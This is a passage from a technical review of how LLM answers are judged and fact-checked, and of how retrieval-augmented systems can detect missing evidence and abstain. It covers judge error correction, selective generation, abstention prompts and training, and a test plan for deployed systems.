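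Lee and colleagues conclude that judges remain vulnerable even as they become more capable. Size alone didn't help, but the problem looks much smaller in recent judges that reason before they answer. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets, and thinking removed most of Qwen3-30B's loss. Prompting an older judge to reason is less reliable. On SciQ, written reasoning reduced GPT-4o's loss on plausible swaps from 22 to 18 points but increased its loss on random swaps from 49 to 66. A firmer instruction to follow the reference cut the loss on random swaps only to 34 points.

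Whether a judge should override the reference depends on which of the two is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found that some judges identified a false reference and graded the reply correctly anyway. This is valuable in a test like MT-Bench, where 15 of 40 references were faulty. Overriding does harm when the reference is newer than the judge's training data, for example when it mentions an item added to a game after the judge was trained. If the judge overrides references without reporting it, test makers can't see either case. They could instead have the judge grade strictly by the reference and separately flag any reference that may be wrong for a person to check.

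### Checking claims by search

Without a reference, the judge can look for evidence. SAFE, a program that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, works much like the FactBench checker, but it also rewrites each claim to make sense on its own and runs several Google searches on it. SAFE has no separate verdict for claims that the search can't settle, so a true but obscure claim can get the same label as a false one.

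The benchmark in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, October 2026) has such a label and also varies the information given to the judge. It takes 85 questions about misleading information from Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, and splits models' answers into claims. Three annotators checked each claim against a fixed set of up to ten web pages from vetted sources and labeled it supported, refuted or lacking enough information. This cost about $7.50 per claim.

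Six models then judged 1,738 of the claims under twelve conditions, which combined three levels of surrounding text with four levels of evidence. The models saw the claim alone, the claim with the date for which the label holds, or the claim with that date, the original question and the full reply. The team scored the verdicts by macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight and runs from 0 to 1. Random guessing scores about 0.31. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the claim with its date, and the second is for the claim with its date, question and reply.

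| Evidence supplied | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | LLM-jp-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.557 → 0.544 | 0.593 → 0.586 | 0.474 → 0.307 |
| The passage the annotators quoted | 0.776 → 0.714 | 0.761 → 0.750 | 0.741 → 0.370 |
| A longer stretch of that page | 0.716 → 0.707 | 0.726 → 0.714 | 0.675 → 0.422 |
| Excerpts from up to ten pages | 0.705 → 0.690 | 0.707 → 0.691 | 0.618 → 0.389 |

Evidence helped every judge, and most of them did better with the quoted passage alone than when they had to find it in a longer text. However, the scores without evidence understate the models' factual knowledge. Almost a third of the claims are labeled "not enough information", which means only that the annotators couldn't confirm or refute them from the pages they had. A judge that correctly calls such a claim true from memory is still marked wrong.

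Including the surrounding reply barely affected Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts but made those of the four smaller open models much less accurate. With the quoted passage as evidence, LLM-jp-4 labeled 54% of the claims supported when given them alone or with only a date, close to the true share of 53%. When also given the question and reply, it labeled 93% supported, although it was instructed to use them only to resolve references such as pronouns. Niwa and colleagues suggest that these models treated the reply as evidence for its own claims. Adding only the date changed the scores by at most 0.063.

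An overall score can also hide the errors that matter most. Given a full page as evidence, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 77% of the supplementary claims but only 67% of those that directly answered the question. All six models were less accurate on the claims that directly answered the question, though the difference was statistically significant for only three.

These results don't show whether a search-based checker fails because it doesn't find the evidence or because it doesn't use it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence through each step of their checker. A search returns candidate passages, a controller decides whether to search again, and a selection step keeps at most eight passages for the judge. The program then checks the judge's verdict against validation rules and changes it to "not enough information" if it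 fails, for instance because the judge marked no passage as agreeing with the verdict.

The team ran 293 claims from three older collections, FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, first against tiny stores made up of the annotators' own evidence. One search delivered the complete evidence to the judge for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Yet the checker was right on only 81%, 74% and 65% of the claims in the three collections. (On AVeriTeC, always answering "refuted" would have scored 66%.)

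Thirty-four claims that the evidence should have decided ended as "not enough information", although the judge had all the evidence for 33 of them. The judge abstained on 15 of those 33 and reached a decision on the other 18, which the validation rules overturned. One of the 18 was the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The judge correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Validation found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". End-to-end accuracy would count this as an error without showing that the cause lay outside the search.

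More searching didn't repair such failures. The more elaborate controllers used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain, which is unsurprising when the first search has already found everything. When the search covered the full collections, with 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia, the accuracy of a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and neither the controllers nor a search agent made up the loss.

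On the Wikipedia claims, that loss occurred on those labeled "not enough information". The tiny stores had contained nothing on the subject of most of these claims, whereas the full Wikipedia has plenty of related text. The judge may have mistaken a near match for proof, though some pages may also settle claims the annotators thought undecidable. This breakdown by label comes from a single 9-billion-parameter model, on claims the team had used while developing the system. But ten judges from eight model families showed the same kinds of abstentions and overturned verdicts on identical evidence, so these problems aren't peculiar to that model.

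### Agreement among repeated answers

A cheaper check needs no documents at all. It puts the same question to a model several times and treats disagreement as a warning. If the model gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$, two independent attempts agree with probability

$$P(\text{agree}) = \sum_a p_a^2.$$

If a model guesses a birthday at random, its answers match in only one in 365 pairs of attempts, so the consistency check catches the guessing. But if a model gives the same wrong date 90% of the time, its answers match in at least 81% of pairs. If another model gives the right date 60% of the time and its other answers vary widely, its answers match in only about 36% of pairs. The check would therefore rate the wrong date as more reliable than the right one.

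This makes the method useful against arbitrary confabulation, and answering twice raised GPT-5's score on SimpleQA when wrong answers lost points. The method offers little protection against errors with a stable cause, such as a widespread misconception in the training data. A model that concludes copper horse armor doesn't exist because it recalls nothing about it can repeat that error every time.

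A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters. Repeating requests can still expose an unstable judge. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent their judge the same 293 requests a second time, 20 of the verdicts changed.

A panel of different models can cancel out errors that its members make separately, but not the errors they share, and their errors overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 items from HealthBench, a test of health conversations, that one judge had graded wrongly. Three LLM judges repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent. On several grading tasks, the middle verdict of the three never beat the best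 single judge, though the comparison somewhat favors the single judge because the study picked it after seeing the results. Other work cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* found that a panel of small judges from different families tracked human raters better than one large judge did.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If a judge's error rates are known, its average verdict can still yield a good estimate of a model's accuracy. Suppose the judge passes correct answers at rate $s$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. If a model's true accuracy is $A$, the judge passes a share

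$$q = A\,s + (1-A)\,f$$

of its answers. Solving for $A$ gives

$$A = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

Suppose a judge passes 70% of all answers. If it passes 90% of correct answers ($s = 0.9$) and 30% of wrong ones ($f = 0.3$), the accuracy of the answers is $(0.7 - 0.3)/(0.9 - 0.3)$, or about 67%. If it passes 50% of wrong answers ($f = 0.5$) and the other rates stay the same, the accuracy is 50%.

A judge's pass rate still needs correcting even when the judge usually agrees with humans. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%, so it estimated the model's accuracy at 62.1%, compared with the humans' 72.0%. It passed 85% of the correct answers ($s = 0.85$) and 3% of the incorrect ones ($f = 0.03$). At these rates, if the judge passed 50% of another model's answers,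 the corrected accuracy estimate would be about 57%.

This correction assumes that both rates carry over to the new model. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* tended to fail answers that were right but underspecified, so a terser model would have a lower $s$, and the correction would still underrate it. Judges also pass wrong answers more often when they wrote them, which raises $f$. If two models have the same 70% pass rate but the second is the judge itself, their true accuracies could be 67% and 50%. The rates should come from a random sample of answers by the model being evaluated, on the same kind of question, with reliable human labels. The judge must also pass correct answers more often than wrong ones, because at $s = f$ its verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

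The corrected accuracy is also unreliable when the hand-labeled sample is small. If the sample contains 20 wrong answers and the judge passed 6 of them, the estimate of $f$ is 0.3, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.52. With $s$ still at 0.9 and the pass rate at 70%, the corrected accuracy ranges from 48% to 73% across that interval. Even if the true $f$ is 0.3, a weak model's observed pass rate can fall below 30% by chance, which makes the corrected accuracy negative.

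Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this instability by estimating everything together. Their method uses a small set of answers with both human and judge verdicts and a large set with judge verdicts only. In the first set, let $n_{cp}$ and $n_{cr}$ be the numbers of correct answers that the judge passed and rejected, and $n_{wp}$ and $n_{wr}$ the same for wrong answers. In the second set, let $m_p$ and $m_r$ be the numbers passed and rejected. Written for accuracy instead of their failure rate, the method looks for the values of $A$, $s$ and $f$ that maximize

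$$\begin{aligned}
\ell ={}& n_{cp}\log(As) + n_{cr}\log\big(A(1-s)\big) \\
&+ n_{wp}\log\big((1-A)f\big) + n_{wr}\log\big((1-A)(1-f)\big) \\
&+ m_p\log q + m_r\log(1-q).
\end{aligned}$$

The first four terms fit the hand-labeled answers, and the last two fit the rest through the pass rate $q$. The new element is a limit on the judge's error rates. Using the human labels, the method computes a range for $s$ and another for $f$, each containing the true rate with 75% probability, and searches only inside them. More labels narrow the ranges. A range that misses the true rate biases the result, so the method accepts a little bias in return for less random variation. When most answers are correct, an error in $s$ affects the result more than an equal error in $f$, because $s$ applies to more of the answers.

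In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, the limits lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with leading alternatives. Making separate estimates for answers grouped by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains where human labels were scarce. The typical size of an error fell by up to about 5% and 16%, respectively. Shen and colleagues didn't test factual questions, where a judge's error rates may vary more because they depend on whether the judge can answer the question correctly itself.

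No such method removes the need for human labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting its verdicts can at best halve the number of labels needed. That is the usual situation for a newly released model that may be better than any available judge. A better judge can also save less than one might expect. If its error rates have to come from the human labels, without the limits that Shen and colleagues add, even an unlimited supply of its verdicts reduces the labels needed for a given precision only by the fraction

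$$\rho^2 = \frac{(s-f)^2\,A(1-A)}{q(1-q)},$$

the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In the example with $s = 0.9$, $f = 0.3$ and an accuracy of 67%, the judge's verdicts are right 83% of the time, but they save only 38% of the labels.

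## What should a retrieval system do when its documents lack the answer?

Results from the Minecraft benchmark, DeclineCraft, can be used to estimate how many questions go wrong at each stage of a system. The searchable pages can answer 700 of its 1,000 questions. Thakur and colleagues found that the search returned the target passage for 91% of these, which leaves 63 without it. Adding the 300 questions that no page answers, the model receives 363 questions without the passage it needs. After one search, the models correctly abstained on 56.4% of the unanswerable questions. If that rate held for all 363, the models would fail to abstain correctly on about 158.

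For $N$ questions, let $u$ be the share that the collection can't answer, $m$ the share of answerable questions for which the search misses the passage, and $r$ the correct abstention rate. Then

$$\text{failures} = N\,\big(u + (1-u)\,m\big)\,(1-r).$$

The formula assumes that models abstain as often when the search has missed a passage as when the question is unanswerable, but Thakur and colleagues measured the 56.4% only on the 300 unanswerable questions. The 63 missed passages concern older facts, which a model may remember or find in another passage. The number of failures could therefore range from 131, if the models handled all 63 questions well, to 194, if they handled them all badly.

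Few real systems face 30% unanswerable questions. If the share were 5% and the other rates stayed the same, the system would fail on about 59 of every 1,000 questions, 37 of them because the search missed a passage. Better search would then be the obvious fix. In the Minecraft mix, even a perfect search would prevent only about 27 of the 158 failures.

The budget also omits errors on questions for which the models received the right passage. On the 700 answerable questions, the models earned 68.5% of the available points and declined to answer only 2.7%. They therefore lost about 220 points, mostly through wrong or incomplete answers that better abstention wouldn't fix.

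### The same gap in three commercial products

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) documents how commercial products handle missing answers. In August 2026, the team put 1,000 short factual questions, three times each, to RAG products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. They had collected one web page per question and uploaded the same pages to all three products. For 18 questions, the page turned out not to contain the answer. The team kept these questions as "canaries" to check whether a product answers without support from its documents.

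| | OpenAI | Google (Gemini) | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 94.8% | 96.8% | 86.6% |
| Correct, when it answered | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Canary trials answered | 12 of 54 | 53 of 54 | 9 of 54 |
| Canary answers that were correct | 6 of 12 | 33 of 53 | 6 of 9 |

A buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the Gemini product, which answered 98.1% of the canary trials. The OpenAI product answered 22.2% and the CustomGPT.ai product 16.7%. The Gemini and OpenAI products received the same instruction to rely on the documents and decline otherwise, so it didn't guarantee compliance. The CustomGPT.ai product didn't receive it because its platform doesn't accept instructions with individual requests.

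Citations did little to help readers spot wrong answers. On the other 982 questions, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers came with sources, and the Gemini product reported retrieved text for all of its wrong answers. Sources and retrieved text show only that the search found something, which may not have been enough to answer the question.

Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai, which they disclose. They have published their logs, and their main score, which subtracts four points for a wrong answer, ranks OpenAI's product first. Eighteen questions are too few to separate the two more cautious products, but the gap to the Gemini product is far too large to be chance. The questions concern public facts, so the models could often answer correctly from memory. Memory wouldn't help with a company's contracts, though the study didn't test private documents.

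The Gemini product ran on Gemini 3 Flash with minimal thinking. Its successor, Gemini 4, does well on hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, but that test is closed-book, so it doesn't show whether Google's retrieval product now declines to answer more often.

### Choosing a response

A system that detects a gap doesn't have to choose between a full answer and a flat refusal.

| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
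|---|---|---|
| Decline and name the missing fact | Only the documents count as authority, or a wrong answer is costly | The user loses answers that the model knew |
| Search again | The collection, or another source, probably has the answer | Near matches pile up and look like evidence |
| Ask the user | The user can supply a missing detail or choose between meanings | The user has to answer a pointless question when the fact is simply absent |
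| Answer the supported part | The parts of the question are independent | The user overlooks the gap |
| Answer from memory and say so | The fact is public and stable, and an error does little harm | The answer is much less reliable than one from the documents |

A search engine does not signal when its results lack the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts it with a web cache, which reports a miss when it lacks a page. A retrieval system therefore needs a separate check of whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question.

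Searching again makes the most sense with a different method or source. Further searching tends to make the system less likely to abstain, so it should limit the number of search rounds and then decide afresh whether to answer.

A retrieval system can ask the user for missing information when the user has it. For example, a dog's owner might ask how much prednisone to give the dog without mentioning its weight, which the owner knows. Asking won't help someone who wants to know how many armor points a new item provides, because the user doesn't have the missing information.

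To give a partial answer, a system must judge each claim separately. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests this on medical questions. Its full method and simple thresholds both kept 95.9% of the critical claims, but 2.6% of the claims the full method kept lacked support, compared with 4.9% for the thresholds. These figures depend on what the paper calls "weak labels", so they are less certain than expert judgments would be.

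A partial answer can easily become a guess with a disclaimer. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 100 questions about Korean regional policy reports, ten of them unanswerable. A plain RAG system refused the unanswerable questions, but also about a fifth of the answerable ones. On the unanswerable questions, a system of five cooperating agents often admitted that evidence was missing but still offered related or speculative information. In regional policy, the related information may be the requested indicator for a different year or region. A useful partial answer would label such a figure with its actual year or region and not guess the requested one.

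A retrieval system should label answers it gives from memory, because they can be far less reliable than its other answers. Across the three commercial products, 45 of the 74 canary answers (61%) were correct, compared with 97–98% of all the answers they gave. Users can't tell which answers are less reliable if both kinds are written in the same confident style, so the label should be part of the answer, for example "The company handbook doesn't cover this. From general knowledge, ...".

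### Selective generation

The simplest automatic rule is to decline whenever a rater judges the context insufficient. Joren and colleagues advise against it because the leading models of 2024 still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Suppose 200 of 500 questions have insufficient context and the model answers 40% of those correctly. The rule would prevent every wrong answer in that group, but it would also discard 80 correct ones. (A service that permits only answers from its documents may accept that loss, since those answers break its rule anyway.)

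Their alternative, selective generation, treats insufficient context as one warning sign to weigh against the model's own confidence:

1. The main model answers the question and rates its confidence, $c$, from 0 to 1. Proprietary models give their two likeliest answers with a probability for each, and the system keeps the likelier one. For open models, the team instead sampled 20 answers per question and had the model judge their correctness repeatedly.
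2. A second model, FLAMe, labels the context sufficient ($s = 1$) or insufficient ($s = 0$). FLAMe can read only short texts, so the system cuts the context into chunks of 1,600 tokens and sets $s = 1$ if any single chunk is sufficient.
3. A logistic regression combines the two signals into an estimated probability that the answer is right:

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(w_0 + w_1 c + w_2 s).$$

4. The system gives the answer if this probability is at least $\tau$, and otherwise declines.

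As in the linear probes, $\sigma$ gives a probability, and the regression learns the weights $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ from questions with known answers. The operator chooses $\tau$. Raising it lowers coverage and should raise selective accuracy.

Solving the rule in step 4 for $c$ makes its effect clearer. If $w_1$ is positive, the system answers when

$$c \;\geq\; \frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} - w_0 - w_2 s}{w_1}.$$

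With the invented weights $w_0 = -2$, $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 1$, and with $\tau = 0.7$, the model needs a confidence of 0.62 to answer from sufficient context and 0.95 to answer from insufficient context. The method therefore requires more confidence when the context is insufficient, but still allows an answer if the model's confidence is very high.

Adding the sufficiency label raised selective accuracy by 2–10% over using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, Gemma 27B gained more than 10% at the strictest settings, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. On Musique, the label did not improve selective accuracy for Gemma 27B, which answered only 18.4% of the questions correctly. The regression gave the label a weight of zero, so the required confidence was the same whether or not the context was labeled sufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that when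 most answers are wrong, low confidence already identifies most of the errors.

When two necessary facts fall into different chunks, no single chunk is sufficient, so in step 2 the system labels the whole context insufficient even though it contains the answer. This weakness may have reduced the gains, and it would affect Musique's chained questions most.

Two other methods for deciding when to answer illustrate the downside of a higher threshold. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B at many thresholds. The method in *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) withholds the riskiest answers on a set of questions with deliberately biased evidence. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

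| | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Correct per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust or Abstain?*, threshold 0.05 | 84.0% | 72.9% | 61 | 23 |
| *Trust or Abstain?*, threshold 0.30 | 74.3% | 79.0% | 59 | 16 |
| *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, all answered | 100% | 52.6% | 53 | 47 |
| *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, riskiest 20% withheld | 80% | 62.0% | 50 | 30 |
| *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, riskiest half withheld | 50% | 78.0% | 39 | 11 |

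Withholding the riskiest 20% of answers removes 3 correct answers and 17 wrong ones. Withholding half removes another 11 correct answers and 19 wrong ones, so this second step loses about three times as many correct answers for each error it prevents. It is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about 0.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. No threshold is best for every service, so an operator should make that comparison for the actual use before choosing $\tau$.

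### Checking the evidence before the model answers

Selective generation produces an answer even when it then withholds it. Chen and colleagues try to detect missing evidence earlier and with less computation, because the main model often fails to detect it. They instructed 12 open models, with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 questions with insufficient evidence, and refused up to 29.7% of 300 questions with sufficient evidence. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen3 32B answered 48.7% of the questions with insufficient evidence, compared with 53.7% for Qwen3 0.6B.

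Their scorer, RINSE, reads the question and the passages and adds up three signals:

- whether every part of the question has a match in some passage;
- whether any passage contains a piece of text that a small reading model prefers to "no answer";
- whether the internal state of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, after reading the top five passages together, resembles its state on sufficient evidence.

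RINSE typically takes 36.5 milliseconds per question. The team tested it on pairs they built, each with sufficient evidence on one side and insufficient evidence on the other. RINSE scored the sufficient side higher in 83.7% of pairs, averaged over six datasets. GPT-6 Luna, given the sufficiency instructions from Joren and colleagues, reached 78.4%. The comparison somewhat favors RINSE because GPT-6 Luna answered only yes or no. In 26–57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, it gave both sides the same label, which counted as half a success. A graded rating from the same model might have scored higher.

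Ranking two versions of the same example is also easier than running a gate, which needs a single threshold for all questions. When Chen and colleagues placed RINSE in front of the 12 models, the models still answered an average of 51.1% of the insufficient cases, down from 63.6%, and 78.3% of the sufficient cases, down from 86.1%. The gate therefore stopped about a fifth of the unsupported answers and about a tenth of the supported ones. It also reduced generation time by 13.3%.

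Checking an answer after drafting it takes more computation, but the system can then examine the model's claims. *SURE-RAG* (2026) splits a drafted answer into claims and compares each with every passage. It then scores the answer by estimating the probability that the passages support it and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. The system gives the answer only if "supported" is the most likely verdict and the score reaches a threshold.

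### Instructions to abstain, and documents that mislead

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to abstain. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested this on three small models: Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, each with five passages. In the "missing" condition, none of the passages contained the answer. In the "misleading" condition, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a false one of the same type, and the other four passages contained no answer. For a question about who sang a certain song, for example, a biographical note on the singer Tami Lynn became one on "Anne Archer". A clean replacement was possible for 532 questions.

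The table gives the share of questions answered, averaged over the models and the two collections. The last column shows the only condition in which the models should answer.

| Policy | Missing | Misleading | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain if the context is insufficient | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning first | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
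| Comparison with the model's own memory | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Comparison of memory with each passage by a separate model | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

The instruction nearly eliminated answers when the evidence was missing, and most of the improvement came from Phi-4-mini on Natural Questions, where its answer rate fell from 26.7% to 1.0%. With a misleading passage, the models still answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the passage's false claim. They did better on HotpotQA, perhaps because a false name often breaks the chain of facts those questions require.

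In a sense the models followed their instructions, which were to use only the context and to abstain if it didn't contain enough information. A passage with a false answer counts as sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition. A stronger instruction of the same kind can't solve this, because the model has to judge whether the passage is true.

The last two policies attempt that by asking the question again without any passages. If the model is fairly confident of its answer from memory and that answer conflicts with the documents, the system abstains. This catches most misleading passages, but the simple comparison also discarded 49.8% of the questions that the models had answered correctly from good passages. Comparing the remembered answer with each passage reduced that loss to 31.0%. The loss occurs because the models answered only 12.0% of the altered questions correctly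 from memory, so a conflict with memory is weak evidence that a document is wrong. Larger models would wrongly abstain less often, but people add retrieval for questions on which the model's memory is missing or out of date.

Setiawan calls both comparisons diagnostic tools and doesn't recommend using them in products. A better safeguard would use evidence from outside the model, such as a second source or the document's date and version, but Setiawan leaves such checks to future work. For a company's own collection, removing superseded documents is probably the most effective step, and it requires no model.

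Setiawan's near-perfect results for missing evidence contrast with those of Chen and colleagues, whose models had a similar instruction and still answered at least 40% of the insufficient cases. Most of the difference is probably due to how much of the needed evidence was missing. Setiawan removed every passage that contained the answer. Chen and colleagues often removed only one of several necessary passages, or paired a passage with a question written to fit it closely, so much of what the question seemed to require was still there. The same instruction may therefore work when the search finds nothing useful but fail when it finds nearly everything needed. Setiawan's models also had to fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain" before giving the answer, which may have made them consider abstaining.

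### Training models to abstain

Training could teach a model to abstain, but the results so far are discouraging. Joren and colleagues trained two small models on 2,000 questions with retrieved text. In one version, every training answer was correct. In two others, they replaced 20% of the answers with "I don't know", in one at random and in the other only where the context was insufficient. Their results on Musique follow.

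| Training answers | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / abstained / wrong | Mistral 7B: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.6% / 53.6% / 26.8% | 28.8% / 11.8% / 59.4% |
| All correct | 29.2% / 31.4% / 39.4% | 31.4% / 0% / 68.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", at random | 26.8% / 37.2% / 36.0% | 23.0% / 1.2% / 75.8% |
| 20% "I don't know", insufficient context | 25.0% / 38.8% / 36.2% | 23.0% / 2.2% / 74.8% |

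Every version of the training made the models abstain less and err more than they had without it. Choosing the "I don't know" examples by whether their context was sufficient made little difference. One likely reason is that the models were still trained to answer without evidence. If the training questions resembled the test questions, about 1,100 of the 2,000 had insufficient context. Relabeling 400 of those as "I don't know" would have left about 700 whose target was a specific answer the context didn't support.

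Trust-Align, which trains models to decline unless the documents state the answer, can make them decline too many answerable questions. On the Minecraft questions, it raised a 3-billion-parameter model's correct abstention rate from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model also declined more than half of the answerable questions, and those refusals were poorly chosen. The 7-billion-parameter version did no better, with a correct abstention rate of 89.7% and an attempt rate of 42.7%.

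Some of the apparent benefit of training may come from the prompt. Abstain-R1 3B was trained with reinforcement learning to answer "I don't know" and name the missing information. With its own prompt template, it correctly abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. When Thakur and colleagues gave the same template to the untrained base model, it abstained on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. The template thus accounts for 40 of the 52 points by which Abstain-R1's abstention rate on unanswerable questions exceeded that of the base model with the standard prompt.

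Training can also target what a model says from memory. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked a base model several questions about each factual claim in a set of training answers. They removed the claims it couldn't recall consistently and trained it on the rest, to avoid teaching it to state facts it hadn't learned. When the resulting 4-billion-parameter model was asked to write 500 short biographies without documents, it refused 252, compared with 4 after ordinary training. The share of its claims supported by Wikipedia rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Most refusals concerned people about whom the ordinarily trained model had made false claims, so they were better chosen than Trust-Align's. This method could suit a system allowed to answer from memory, though the experiments didn't include retrieval.

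Training also affects only one model. Chen and colleagues point out that developers have to repeat the training after every update, and that customers can't fully control it in a model they reach only through a provider's interface. A threshold outside the model avoids both problems and can differ between services, such as a medical service and a film guide. Operators would do well to try the prompt and a threshold before training.

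### A test plan for a deployed system

A test should begin with the rules of the service, because the same reply can pass or fail depending on them. Do Rosario and colleagues counted every answer to a canary as a violation, even correct ones, whereas Thakur and colleagues accepted answers from memory if the model could really know them. Once the operator has set the rules, seven sets of questions cover the main situations.

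| Question set | How to make it | Response wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Sample real user questions and have an expert write reference answers from the documents | A correct answer that the documents support |
| Answerable, passage withheld | Remove the passages with the answer from the search results and put the next-best ones in their place | An admission that the text lacks the answer, or a labeled answer from memory if the rules allow it |
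| Absent everywhere | Hold back new or internal documents and ask about facts found only there | An admission of ignorance, without a premise denial |
| Absent from the documents, but widely known | Ask about public facts on neighboring topics | A refusal or a labeled answer, depending on the rules |
| Partly covered | Remove one of several necessary facts | The supported part and a clear statement of the gap |
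| Misleading | Add an outdated or altered version of a document beside the correct one | The current answer, or a warning about the conflict |
| Underspecified | Delete a detail that only the user can supply | A question to the user |

The program by Foo and colleagues can automatically produce questions with withheld entries, although somebody should check by hand that nothing else in the collection gives the answer away. Keeping the number of passages constant is important because, in one collection that Chen and colleagues examined, counting passages identified the side with sufficient information in 89.1% of pairs. Unanswerable questions should also sound as if the documents could answer them. On SQuAD 2.0, counting the words a question shared with the passage distinguished answerable questions from unrelated ones in 99.3% of pairs, but from unanswerable questions that people had written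 about the same passage in only 57.3%.

The report should give these rates side by side:

- how often the search delivers the necessary passage;
- the attempt rate and accuracy on answerable questions;
- the correct abstention rate for each kind of missing answer, with premise denials and hedges listed separately;
- coverage and selective accuracy on a random sample of real questions.

A single average of these would depend on how many questions of each kind the test contains. To estimate failures in actual use, the operator can have someone check a few hundred real queries against the collection. This check gives $u$ for the error budget, and the test gives $m$ and $r$.

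Small question sets give only rough estimates. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 questions, and getting within 5 points takes about 385. Even a system that handles all 18 canaries correctly could still fail on up to 15% of such questions, while a perfect result on 300 would reduce that limit to 1%. Do Rosario and colleagues asked the same 18 questions three times, which measures how stable the replies are but adds little information about other questions.

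Saving the retrieved passages with every reply lets the operator find the cause of a failure. In trial runs, Do Rosario and colleagues found that in a third of the CustomGPT.ai product's failures, the product had retrieved text containing the answer but still abstained or answered wrongly. Better search wouldn't have prevented those failures. The operator should also repeat the whole test after changing the model, the prompt or the search, because even a change that makes answers more accurate can make the system abstain less often.
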